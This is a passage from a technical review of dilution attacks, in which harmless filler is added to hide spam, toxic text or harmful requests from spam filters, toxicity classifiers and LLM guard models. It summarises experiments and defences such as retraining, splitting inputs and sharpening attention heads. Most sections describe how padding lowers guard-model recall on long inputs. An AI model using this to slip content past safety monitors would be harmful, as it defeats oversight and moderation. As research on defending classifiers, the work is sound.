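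Lowd and Meek tested retraining as a defense, using 10,000 new messages. They padded the spam in half of them with up to 100 words per message, added that half to the training data with extra weight, and tested the filters on the other half. Before retraining, padding with words from the longer search reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for logistic regression. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked unpadded spam, and they did slightly better than before on unpadded spam.

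The padding in the test came from the same word lists as the padding in the training data, so the experiment shows only that a filter can learn to discount padding it has seen. It did not test padding from a new list. Lowd and Meek admitted that they were assuming, and hoping, that operators could retrain filters faster than spammers could find new words.

Filler can also come from real messages. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, trained filters on about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones, from many sources, then combined spam with portions of legitimate mail. According to Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, some of the combined messages were two-thirds spam and others one-third. Four filters that were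 up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail dropped to between 50% and 75% on the combined messages. One of them, SpamProbe, looks at phrases, as CRM114 does, so looking at phrases was not enough to protect it against filler taken from real mail. Retraining on an equal mix of ordinary and combined messages restored much of the lost accuracy.

Retraining may make the filter block more legitimate mail, because the filler often consists of words that legitimate senders need. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common words to the spam they used for training and testing. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Their remedy was to have the filter ignore common words or treat them as neutral.

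An attacker may also send messages solely to corrupt the next round of training. Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker who knew enough about a specific legitimate email could keep it out of the recipient's inbox 90% of the time. Graham-Cumming had less success, sending a self-training filter 341,700 extra spam messages and getting only 101 of 3,417 real ones delivered. An operator who retrains often still has to check the messages the filter learns from.

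### Treating a message as spam if any part is

Retraining changes how the filter scores the filler, but a filter could instead find the harmful span and classify it separately. Graham suggested in 2003 that when a message mixes very spammy and very innocent words, a filter might check whether the spammy ones occur close together. In *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques*, Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006) proposed checking the links, since a spammer who wants customers has to include one that works. Their filter would classify the linked websites and block the message if any of them was spam, regardless of the surrounding text. They published the design without test results.

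Jorgensen and colleagues applied multiple instance learning to the text of emails. This method represents each example as a "bag" of several instances, and only the bag has a label. It came from drug research, where a molecule can take many shapes and counts as active if at least one of them binds to the target. Here the bag is an email and the instances are parts of its text. The email counts as spam if at least one part is spam, even if the rest is legitimate.

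Their filter uses logistic regression to give each part a probability pⱼ of being spam, and combines them like this:

P(message is spam) = 1 − Π (1 − pⱼ)

If one part of a message has a spam probability of 0.95 and another has 0.02, the message's score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.95. The legitimate part cannot lower the score, whereas an average of the two would be below 0.5. Training adjusts the word weights until the scores for whole messages match their labels, so nobody has to mark which part of a message is spam.

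The formula protects against filler only if the filler and the spam end up in different parts. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing a message:

- Half splitting cuts it in the middle.
- Term splitting sorts its words into three groups, according to whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral in the training data.
- Projection measures how far the message points in the direction of typical spam and of typical legitimate mail, and treats the two results as parts.
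- Subtraction takes the difference between the message and the average spam message, and between the message and the average legitimate one.

The researchers used 36,674 emails from a public collection, sorted by date into eleven sets. Each filter was trained on one set and tested on the next, which gave ten tests. They listed 1,000 words that were much more common in legitimate mail than in spam, and added as many as 500 of them to half the spam in each test set. For every test, they set the threshold so that precision was 0.9, then measured recall. The table also gives the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

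| Filter | Recall, no padding | Recall, 500 words added | AUROC, no padding | AUROC, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term splitting | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Half splitting | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.966 | 0.762 |
| Projection | 0.938 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.702 |
| Subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 | 0.962 | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.981 | 0.702 |
| Support vector machine, whole message | 0.984 | 0.531 | 0.979 | 0.664 |
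| Naive Bayes, whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 | 0.976 | 0.611 |

Only half of the spam had padding, so these recall figures understate the effect of padding. A filter that caught all the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam would have a recall of 0.5. Naive Bayes had that recall, and logistic regression's was not much higher.

Term splitting did best because the added words went into the group typical of legitimate mail and left the spam group unchanged, much as they would in a filter without negative weights. Projection and subtraction calculate both parts from the whole message, so the added words affect both. Subtraction was no better than ordinary logistic regression.

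Term splitting had an AUROC of 0.946 on ordinary mail, compared with 0.981 for logistic regression. It outperformed logistic regression only when the padding reached about 40 words. An operator who sees little padding would lose accuracy by switching to term splitting.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly which words each filter used. They added every word on a list tailored to the training data, this time to all the spam. Recall fell to between 0.03 and 0.06 for the three filters that scored whole messages, and to 0.743 for term splitting. Precision was no longer fixed, and was only 0.772 for term splitting. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, although a real spammer would be unlikely to know so much.

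Jorgensen and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment. Adding ten words from the list to half of the spam in the training data raised logistic regression's recall on the most heavily padded test by about a third. With 30 words, the padding started to help the filter recognise spam. Term splitting was the exception, as its recall fell by 5.5% after training on spam with ten added words, though it was still the best of the filters. As in Lowd and Meek's experiment, the filler in training and testing came from the same list. Jorgensen and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of retraining and the main advantage of their own method, which worked without training on any padded spam.

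### Why cutting a message in half was not enough

Half splitting worked well until the padding exceeded about 50 words. The first words added to the end of a message mostly go into the lower half, leaving the upper half as spammy as before. But each half grows with the message. If a spammer adds 500 words to the end of a 100-word message, the upper half has 300 words, of which 200 are filler. Splitting has then only doubled the harmful share, from 17% in the whole message to 33% in the upper half. The filter still adds up word weights within each half, so the 200 good words can outweigh the 100 bad ones.

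Cutting a text into a fixed number of equal parts gives limited protection against padding. With ten parts, the harmful share of any one part is at most ten times that of the whole text, and a spammer can offset this by adding more filler. Parts of a fixed length don't grow with the message, which is one reason to prefer them when splitting long inputs for guard models.

The effectiveness of half splitting depends on where the filler is placed. Jorgensen and colleagues tested the method again with the same 500 words spread through the message instead of added at the end. Both halves then contained spam mixed with filler, and recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506, about what a filter would get if it missed all the padded spam. Spreading out the filler made no difference to the other three methods, which ignore word order. Splitting messages into shorter parts would help only if some parts still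 contained enough spam to recognise and too little filler to mask it.

### Using only the most telling words

Ignoring words that carry little information helps a filter resist padding with random filler. Graham's filter, for example, ignored words that appeared fewer than three times in its training mail, so most dictionary words had no effect on it.

Ignoring uninformative words helps much less against well-chosen filler, because words strongly typical of legitimate mail are among the most informative. Jorgensen and colleagues kept only the 500 most informative features, and only about 10% of the words they added were among them. A message with 500 added words therefore had about 50 that affected its classification, which was enough to defeat the whole-message filters. SpamBayes, which mostly ignored near-neutral words, also failed in Wittel and Wu's test.

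Neither experiment compared the same filter with and without this kind of selection under attack, so the selection may have provided some protection. A filter with fewer features gives a spammer fewer useful words to find, but it may also rely more heavily on each one.

### A filter that cut off the filler

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested a filter based on data compression. It builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, then classifies a message by which model compresses it better. The filter works with characters instead of words, which makes it harder to evade with misspellings. Filler that resembles legitimate mail can still cause it to misclassify spam, because the model built from legitimate mail compresses the filler well.

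By default, the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the researchers had put the filler at the end. The filter therefore missed some or all of the filler in longer messages, and on unprocessed emails it at first seemed to resist padding much better than the others. When the researchers raised the limit to 5,000 bytes, recall with 500 added words was 0.702, and at 10,000 bytes it was 0.627. On the processed emails used for the other filters, which had no formatting and fewer headers, recall was 0.503 and 0.482 at the same limits.

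The short limit happened to protect the filter, but only because the filler came after the spam. If the filler had come first, the limit could have cut off the spam instead. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam was a more dependable fix in this experiment. The filter then withstood every amount of padding tested, though the words again came from the same list.

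## Toxicity and hate speech classifiers

Toxicity and hate speech classifiers mostly deal with shorter texts than spam filters do. In the collections compared in *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola et al., 2018), the average tweet had about 20 words and the average Wikipedia comment 84, so a few dozen added words can make up most of the text. Many of these classifiers are also neural networks that take account of context, so a friendly word doesn't have to count in favour of the whole comment the way it does in a naive Bayes filter.

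A network can still learn from its training labels to treat friendly words as a sign of harmlessness. Annotators usually label a whole comment as toxic or not, without marking the toxic words, and the network learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. Even unpadded toxic comments are mostly harmless text. *MUTEX* (2026) describes a collection of Urdu posts in which annotators did mark the toxic words, which made up less than 30% of the tokens in most posts.

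Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding hateful material to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, but a hateful comment may remain hateful after ordinary material is added. Standard training does not enforce this asymmetry.

### Tests with 10 to 50 added words

Gröndahl and colleagues reproduced seven classifiers from earlier papers, five that used words as features and two that used short sequences of characters. The researchers altered the hateful test texts by misspelling words, adding or removing spaces, or appending between 10 and 50 harmless words. The appended words were either common English words or words common in the non-hateful training texts, which an attacker would have to know or guess.

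The table gives F1 scores on the hate class for attacks that only append words. "Retrained" means the researchers added padded examples to the training data.

| Classifier and training texts | No padding | Common words | Common words, retrained | Non-hateful words | Non-hateful words, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
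| Character neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Word neural network, hateful vs other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Word neural network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Word neural network, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent word network, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
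| Word logistic regression, hateful, offensive and other tweets | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

These figures understate the loss of recall. If a classifier flags T of N hateful texts and raises F false alarms, then

F1 = 2T / (T + F + N)

The harmless test texts stayed the same, so only T could change before retraining. Halving T reduces F1 by less than half, so recall fell by a larger proportion than the F1 scores in the table.

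Padding barely affected the word-based logistic regression. The model had three classes, and most of its non-hateful training tweets were labelled offensive. Padding works by making a text resemble the class that the attacker wants, and Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that ordinary words had little effect here because they are not typical of offensive tweets.

Character features helped against misspellings and changed spacing, because parts of a disguised word survive, but Gröndahl and colleagues found that appended words affected character and word models about equally. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the character models were tested on Wikipedia comments and the word models on tweets. With an average of 30 words added, the original text still makes up 74% of an 84-word comment but only 40% of a 20-word tweet. If the added words had made up the same share of both, the character models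 might have done worse.

The training data mattered at least as much as the features. Two networks with the same design, trained on different tweets, scored 0.64 and 0.18 with common words added. The weaker one was trained on only about 2,400 tweets and had a small vocabulary. It replaced every word outside that vocabulary with the same token, which it associated with non-hateful text. Some of the common words may have lowered its score only because they were missing from its vocabulary.

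Retraining brought most of the classifiers close to their original scores, but as in the spam experiments, the filler in training and testing came from the same source. Retraining also made the three-class model worse, and it left one of the tweet models at 0.27 when the filler came from non-hateful texts. Gröndahl and colleagues blame the shortage of hateful tweets, which made up only about 5% of both models' training data. If nearly all the padded examples are harmless, a classifier can learn to treat the filler as a sign of harmlessness.

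### Disguised words and short filler

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, reported that simple attacks could cut recall by more than 50%. That figure comes from two attacks used together. One disguised toxic words by altering their characters. The other added "distractors", which were harmless stretches of the comment repeated at its end. For BERT, the researchers also tested the attacks separately:

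| Attack | Recall, Wikipedia comments | Recall, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.721 |
| Distractors | 0.882 (−3.6%) | 0.650 (−9.8%) |
| Disguised words | 0.608 (−33%) | 0.313 (−57%) |
| Both | 0.597 (−35%) | 0.342 (−53%) |

Disguising the toxic words accounts for nearly all of the loss. Adding distractors as well made almost no further difference on Wikipedia comments and slightly raised recall on tweets. Kurita and colleagues explain that disguise removes the evidence of toxicity that distractors would only dilute.

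This was a mild test of padding, though. The filler came from the comment itself, so a short comment received little of it and the harmful share could not fall far. The filler also added no new words that the classifier might associate with harmless text. BERT tolerated a little repetition, but the experiment didn't test filler several times the length of the comment or filler chosen to look harmless.

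Even the small loss in recall may have been partly due to the thresholds, which Kurita and colleagues chose on the training data and kept fixed. With distractors, BERT's AUROC fell only from 0.974 to 0.970 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.889 to 0.881 on tweets, so it still ranked toxic texts above harmless ones almost as well as before. A slightly lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost recall, as it did for Bosco and Srinivasan's activation probe.

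Kurita and colleagues also tested their own model, which was designed to recognise disguised words and combined mean, maximum and attention pooling. Distractors cut its recall by 9.4% on Wikipedia comments and 4.5% on tweets, a larger drop than BERT's on the comments but a smaller one on the tweets. Maximum pooling didn't make the model immune, because it took the maximum of each internal feature, not of a harm score. The final layers could also still use the mean, which filler dilutes.

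Training on distractors raised BERT's recall on padded Wikipedia comments from 0.882 to 0.904, but left it at 0.650 on tweets. The tweet results are noisy because the test set had only 860 tweets, and the entire drop in recall caused by distractors comes from about 20 of them. Training on both attacks also lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered text, from 0.685 to 0.653 for Wikipedia comments and from 0.730 to 0.685 for tweets.

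### Added words and current detectors

Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, tested nine existing detectors on comments altered in nine ways, including adding random non-toxic words before the text. They report accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly. The first column below is estimated from each detector's average accuracy on altered text and its reported percentage drop from ordinary text.

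| Detector | Ordinary text (estimated) | Added words | Average of all nine alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87% | 64% | 65% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87% | 82% | 64% |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 86% | 80% | 58% |
| Detoxify, original | 89% | 76% | 63% |
| ToxicRoBERTa | 83% | 80% | 55% |
| ToxicBERT | 72% | 75% | 62% |
| Paradetox | 87% | 73% | 56% |
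| DeTox | 82% | 67% | 58% |

For eight of the nine detectors, adding words did less damage than the average alteration, often much less. Most of the other alterations disguised words, so the result agrees with Kurita and colleagues' finding that disguising them is the more serious threat to toxicity classifiers.

The figures do not reliably show how often padding succeeds. Kang and colleagues kept only altered texts that had already fooled a detector, so their test is harder than one using ordinary padded comments. They also altered harmless texts so that a detector could not use the alteration itself as a clue. A fall in accuracy may therefore reflect false alarms as well as missed toxic comments, and the published results do not separate the two.

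ContiGuard, the researchers' own detector, scored 90% on text with added words. It combines a BERT encoder with a language model's notes on what a text may mean, and it is trained on each kind of alteration in turn. Unlike the other detectors, it was trained on text from the same tool that produced the test text, which may explain much of its advantage. Kang and colleagues also trained ordinary BERT classifiers on one alteration at a time. These did well on that alteration but poorly on most others, sometimes no better than chance, so retraining a classifier against padding is unlikely to protect it against misspellings, or vice versa.

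### Toxic sentences in longer texts

None of these experiments used long documents. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic, offensive and hateful sentences with harmless ones in texts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They asked three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful sentences. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. Recall was generally highest when the harmful sentences came at the beginning.

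A model's recall on harmful sentences is different from its chance of catching a text that contains them. Suppose a text has ten harmful sentences and the model has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its expected recall is only 50%, but it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one, which gives it grounds to flag the text. If a padded text has only one harmful sentence, that chance falls to 50%.

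Judging sentences one at a time avoided dilution but produced many false alarms. Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic Wikipedia sentences this way, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. BERT-based classifiers often have to split long texts anyway, because they accept only about 500 tokens at once. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which measured toxicity in peer reviews, scored overlapping windows of text separately and kept the highest score.

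### What happened to Perspective

Perspective is the best-known target of these attacks, but there is little evidence that padding defeats it. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues took nine insulting sentences that Perspective scored between 0.88 and 0.99, removed the spaces and added one friendly word, which lowered the scores to between 0.15 and 0.37. Removing the spaces also removed the word boundaries, and they did not test Perspective with added words alone, so the result is little evidence about padding. They also found that inserting a curse word into "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82. In a text that short, one strong word could easily outweigh the friendly ones.

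The model behind the service has since changed. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that takes bytes instead of words as input and makes its prediction from the vector at the first position, as BERT does. Like a guard model, it therefore combines evidence from across the text only through attention. The developers tested it on disguised spellings, emoji and mixed languages, but not on padding.

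Talas and Hutchings (2023) discovered Perspective's truncation of long texts while scoring song lyrics from a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise*, and they reported it to Google as a bug. The truncation may have contributed to Perspective's 64% accuracy in Kang and colleagues' test, because the filler came first and could have pushed part of a longer comment past the cutoff. Dilution and false alarms are other possible causes.

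Results from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer toxic ones. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the padding tests or run better ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but researchers can't use that archive to score newly padded versions of them.

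They recommend that new projects use open models with fixed versions, which researchers can keep and retest. OpenAI's moderation service, which is also free, does not meet that standard because the company can change the model without changing its name.

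## Guard models reading long inputs

A guard model has no explicit pooling rule, so researchers have to measure how much filler it can handle instead of calculating it from a formula. The most detailed measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who tested open guard models on texts of up to 32,768 words and then examined six of the models internally to find out why they failed.

### The benchmark

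Chen and colleagues collected harmful and harmless user prompts and chatbot responses from 17 safety benchmarks. They used passages from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles as filler. Because Wikipedia describes crimes and weapons, they ran several guard models on every passage and discarded any that at least one model flagged.

They then placed each sample in filler, at eight lengths that doubled from 256 words to 32,768. The sample was at the start of the text, at the end, or at one of three points in between. Each text had two versions, one with random passages as filler and one with passages on a topic similar to the sample's. This produced 30,400 texts, 17,600 of them with a harmful span. Because the filler is harmless, a perfect guard model would give the same verdict on a sample at every length.

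The table shows recall at five of the lengths, and the false positive rate at the shortest and longest. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 | 19 | 20 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 | 33 | 22 |
| GuardReasoner | 88 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
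| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 | 15 | 5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83 | 78 | 70 | 50 | 32 | 11 | 5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64 | 47 | 17 | 22 | 25 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85 | 80 | 69 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 5 |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78 | 69 | 37 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 46 |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 77 | 60 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 38 | 26 | 16 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
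| WildGuard | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 | 16 | 43 |
| ShieldGemma | 41 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The paper speaks of 15 guard models, but there are 13. The two Qwen3Guard models can also label a text "controversial", and the researchers list each of them twice, once counting that label as unsafe and once as safe. The table here uses the stricter count. Over all 15 rows, mean recall fell by 50 points, from 73% to 23%. The share of harmless texts that the models passed changed by only 1.3 points. (The paper's text calls this a fall, but the figures in its table add up to a rise.)

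WildGuard, a 2024 model from the research institute Ai2, went from catching 86% of the harmful texts to catching 2 out of 2,200. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, started at 84% and still caught 69%. Newer models are not reliably better, since Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, ended at 7%. Having a model write out its reasons along with the verdict is not enough either. GuardReasoner and Nemotron Reasoning both do this, and their catch rates fell by 44 and 63 percentage points, respectively.

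A guard model gives its verdict as text, and on a very long input it may also fail by producing text that contains no verdict. Chen and colleagues counted such outputs as wrong, whatever the right answer was. At 32,768 words, they made up 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's, which accounts for most of the two models' apparent false positives. An operator who blocks every text without a readable verdict would stop some of the harmful texts counted as missed here, along with many harmless ones.

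The paper also describes the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuard V2 fell to 17% at 4,096 words and then rose to 25%. ShieldGemma passed every text, harmful or not, at the two longest lengths. This looks more like the model failing on inputs of this size than like dilution.

### A drift towards "safe"

For nine of the 13 models, the false positive rate fell along with recall. Filler made these models more likely to answer "safe" for harmful and harmless texts alike, much as a higher threshold would. The activation probe that Bosco and Srinivasan tested had the same problem, and a new threshold solved it. Whether a new threshold would also work for these models depends on how well they still separate long harmful texts from long harmless ones.

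Chen and colleagues do not report recall at a fixed false positive rate, but the two ways of counting "controversial" allow a rough comparison for Qwen3Guard-Gen. At 256 words, with "controversial" counted as safe, it caught 57% of harmful texts with a false positive rate of 4%. At 32,768 words, with "controversial" counted as unsafe, it caught 33% with a false positive rate of 5%. Recall therefore fell by at least 23 points at a similar false positive rate, compared with 54 points when "controversial" is counted as unsafe at both lengths. More than half of the 54-point loss looks like a shifted threshold, which an operator could correct by setting a separate threshold for long texts. The rest is a loss in the model's ability to distinguish harmful texts from safe ones.

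### Harmful share and length

In the control mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful sample instead of adding filler, to separate the effect of length from that of a shrinking share of harmful content.

Average recall for the 13 models fell from 76% to 25% with filler and from 85% to 68% with repetition. Length alone accounted for about 18 points of the fall with filler, and the shrinking harmful share accounted for the other 33. At 256 words, recall was already 9 points lower with filler than with repetition, as expected, because most of the samples are much shorter than that and even the shortest texts contained some filler.

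The split is only approximate. A text that repeats a harmful request a hundred times gives the model a hundred chances to detect it, so the repetition may hide part of the performance lost to length. Chen and colleagues attribute the 18 points to factors such as limits on how much text a model can take in. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) likewise lists dilution as one of three causes of failure on long inputs, along with truncation and drift in the model's internal states.

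Detection fell gradually as the harmful share of the padded text shrank. Where the harmful span made up at least half of the text, the models caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful responses. Where it made up less than 0.5%, they still caught 32% and 34%. These figures also reflect the effect of length, because the texts with the smallest harmful shares are also the longest. The mean-pooled classifier in the earlier worked example stopped flagging at a share of 20%, so guard models tolerate far more dilution than plain averaging would, although catching only about a third of harmful texts is still a poor result.

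Recall also depended on the position of the harmful span. In prompts, it was higher when the span was at the start or end than when it was in between, by 7 points at 256 words and by 31 points at 16,384. In responses, recall was highest at every length when the span came first. One possible reason is that guard models learn to detect requests at the edges of a user's message, and compliance or refusal in the first words of a reply. An evaluation that always puts the harmful span first will overestimate recall on long texts.

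### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for the mechanism in six of the models. They focused on the last token of the input, because the model computes its verdict from the vector at that position. They measured how much of that token's attention went to the harmful span, to the filler and to everything else, such as the instructions to the guard model.

As the texts grew, attention on the harmful span fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and almost all of the lost attention went to the filler. When the text instead consisted of repeated copies of the harmful sample, attention on harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256.

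They then measured the margin, the model's score for answering "unsafe" minus its score for answering "safe". The model flags the text if the margin is above zero. In all six models the average margin shrank as they added filler, and in several the margin fell below zero for a large part of the texts. With repeated samples, the margin did not fall consistently.

So attention, margin and recall all go down together. That would happen even if they had nothing to do with one another, as long as each of them declines with length. To check, the researchers took the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths and computed partial correlations, which remove whatever the logarithm of the length can predict:

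| Pair | Correlation | With length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the harmful span and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention on the harmful span and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The second row carries little information, because the verdict follows from the margin almost by definition. The other two are more informative, but their 48 points come from only six models, and a model that attends more to harmful text at every length may also be better in other ways. Controlling for length does not address that possibility. Chen and colleagues say that these correlations are consistent with their explanation but do not establish causation.

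The first of two further interventions hid the filler in texts of 8,192 words or more, so that the models could attend only to the harmful span and the instructions. Recall rose from 48% to 70%. A comparison condition hid the harmful span instead and left an equal amount of random filler visible, and the models flagged 24% of the texts. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part is kept. The 24% is odd because the harmful span was hidden. It is higher than the 17% of harmless texts that the same six models flagged in the benchmark's test portion, so the masking itself may have affected their output.

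The second intervention changed attention directly, which Liu's study of hidden statements had not done. It relied on the fact that a few attention heads do most of the work. In each model, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful span supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. To find heads that single out harmful text, the researchers computed for each head

selectivity = (attention on the harmful span / tokens in the span) ÷ (attention on the filler / tokens in the filler)

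A head with a selectivity of 1 treats harmful text and filler alike. Heads were ranked by selectivity at every input length, and the 5% that ranked highest overall were selected. In those heads, the attention from the last token to the harmful span was multiplied, and the total was rescaled to 1. Recall rose by 1.5 points with a factor of two, 3.8 with a factor of four and 6.4 with a factor of eight. Applying the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly.

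This is causal evidence that attention in those heads affects the verdict, but the effect is small. Average attention on the span had fallen by a factor of 3 to 5, so an eightfold boost should more than make up for the loss in the boosted heads. Yet it recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. The remaining damage may come through the other 95% of heads. It may also arise earlier, when the tokens before the last one mix information from the harmful span and the filler.

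The experiments show that filler causes both attention and recall to fall, because the researchers controlled the amount of filler and the repeated texts rule out length as the whole explanation. They also show that restoring attention in a few heads brings back some of the recall. The claim that lost attention explains most of the failures is still a hypothesis supported by correlations.

### Sharpening selected heads

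The amplification experiment is no use as a defence, because it requires knowing where the harmful span is. Chen and colleagues turned it into one by making the selected heads more decisive about whatever they already favour. In those heads they divide the attention logits by a number τ smaller than 1 before the softmax:

attention weights = softmax(logits / τ)

Setting τ to 0.5 doubles every gap between logits. In the earlier worked example, this let the harmful span keep half the weight in a text about 150 times as long. A real guard model gains far less, because the selected heads are a small part of the network and sharpening helps only where a head already gives the harmful span a higher logit than the filler.

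The best amount of sharpening varies with the model and the length of the text, so the researchers chose the settings on one part of their benchmark and tested on the rest. The mean F1 score for the six models rose from 65 to 76 out of 100. The false positive rate also rose, from 17% to 22%, so part of the improvement comes from flagging more texts overall. On two other collections, made by adding Wikipedia passages to chatbot responses, F1 rose from 52 to 71 and from 54 to 69 while the false positive rate fell by 6 and 9 points, so the models got better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

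The gains behind these averages varied widely between models. Over five test sets, the two NemotronGuard models gained 28 and 27 points, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen, which already coped better with filler, gained less than 2. Sharpening also leaves most of the problem in place at the greatest length. The best single setting for all six models raised F1 at 32,768 words from 40 to 56, compared with 83 for the untouched models at 256 words. Too much sharpening can also lower performance on short texts, where the strongest setting tested reduced F1 from 83 to 79 at the shortest length.

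Sharpening multiplies the amount of text processed by about 1.5 to 1.8, because the system first runs the unmodified model and sharpens only if that model flags nothing. It also requires access to the model's internals, so anyone who rents a guard model through an online service cannot use it. Splitting the text into chunks does not require this access and gave larger gains, but it used more computation and produced more false alarms.

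### Other filler and other models

Guard models might be unusually easy to mislead with encyclopedia articles, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the six models with other filler, using source code, Chinese Wikipedia, and real conversations between people and chatbots.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words | F1 over all lengths | F1 with sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
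| Conversation | 69% | 44% | 27% | 47 | 59 |
| Code | 84% | 66% | 49% | 68 | 77 |
| Chinese | 72% | 51% | 39% | 57 | 68 |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points in each case. All three used the same harmful samples, so the gap between code and conversation is probably due to the filler. A request in plain English may stand out more among lines of code than among other people's requests, which fits Liu's finding that similar statements interfere much more than random words do. The exact figures are uncertain because each length had only 50 harmful samples.

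General chat models show dilution too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and all three found fewer of the harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones increased. The texts had 10 to 100 harmful sentences and up to 200 sentences in total, and the researchers repeated every setting 128 times with different sentences.

The models still listed roughly the right number of sentences, naming about a tenth of them when a tenth of the text was harmful, but more of their choices were wrong. A model may therefore correctly detect that a long text contains something harmful but point to the wrong sentence. This test was milder than the Wikipedia benchmark because the harmful share never fell below 5%.

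It also compares implicit harm, such as an insult made by insinuation, with open abuse, which the guard model benchmark does not do. All three models were worse at recognising implicit harm. Even when reading one sentence at a time, Qwen 2.5 caught 87% of the openly offensive sentences and 59% of the implicit ones. I expect it takes less filler to hide a sentence that a model barely recognises on its own.

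### Retrieved documents

Filler can come from the application as well as from an attacker. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guard model that checks the whole prompt then has to judge a short question surrounded by several pages of reference text.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested how adding relevant passages to the input affects five models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards. They added the five most relevant Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and counted flips, the cases where the passages changed a model's verdict.

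When the models judged the questions, an average of 10.9% of verdicts flipped, and 72% of those flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst: 24% of its verdicts flipped, about nine in ten of them from right to wrong, which works out to a loss of roughly 19 points of recall. When the models judged chatbot responses to the questions, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The responses had no labels, so the researchers read 150 of the flipped cases and found that 64% had changed for the worse.

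A single passage caused most of the flips, and going up to ten added few more, so She et al. conclude that length is probably not the main cause. That seems to conflict with the steady decline in the Wikipedia benchmark, but the direction of the flips can change even when their number barely does. With one passage, only about half of the flips by Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 were for the worse, so the passage mostly made their verdicts less stable. With ten passages, 75% of Llama Guard 3's flips and 95% of Llama Guard 4's were for the worse. For these two models, more text meant more missed questions, as dilution predicts.

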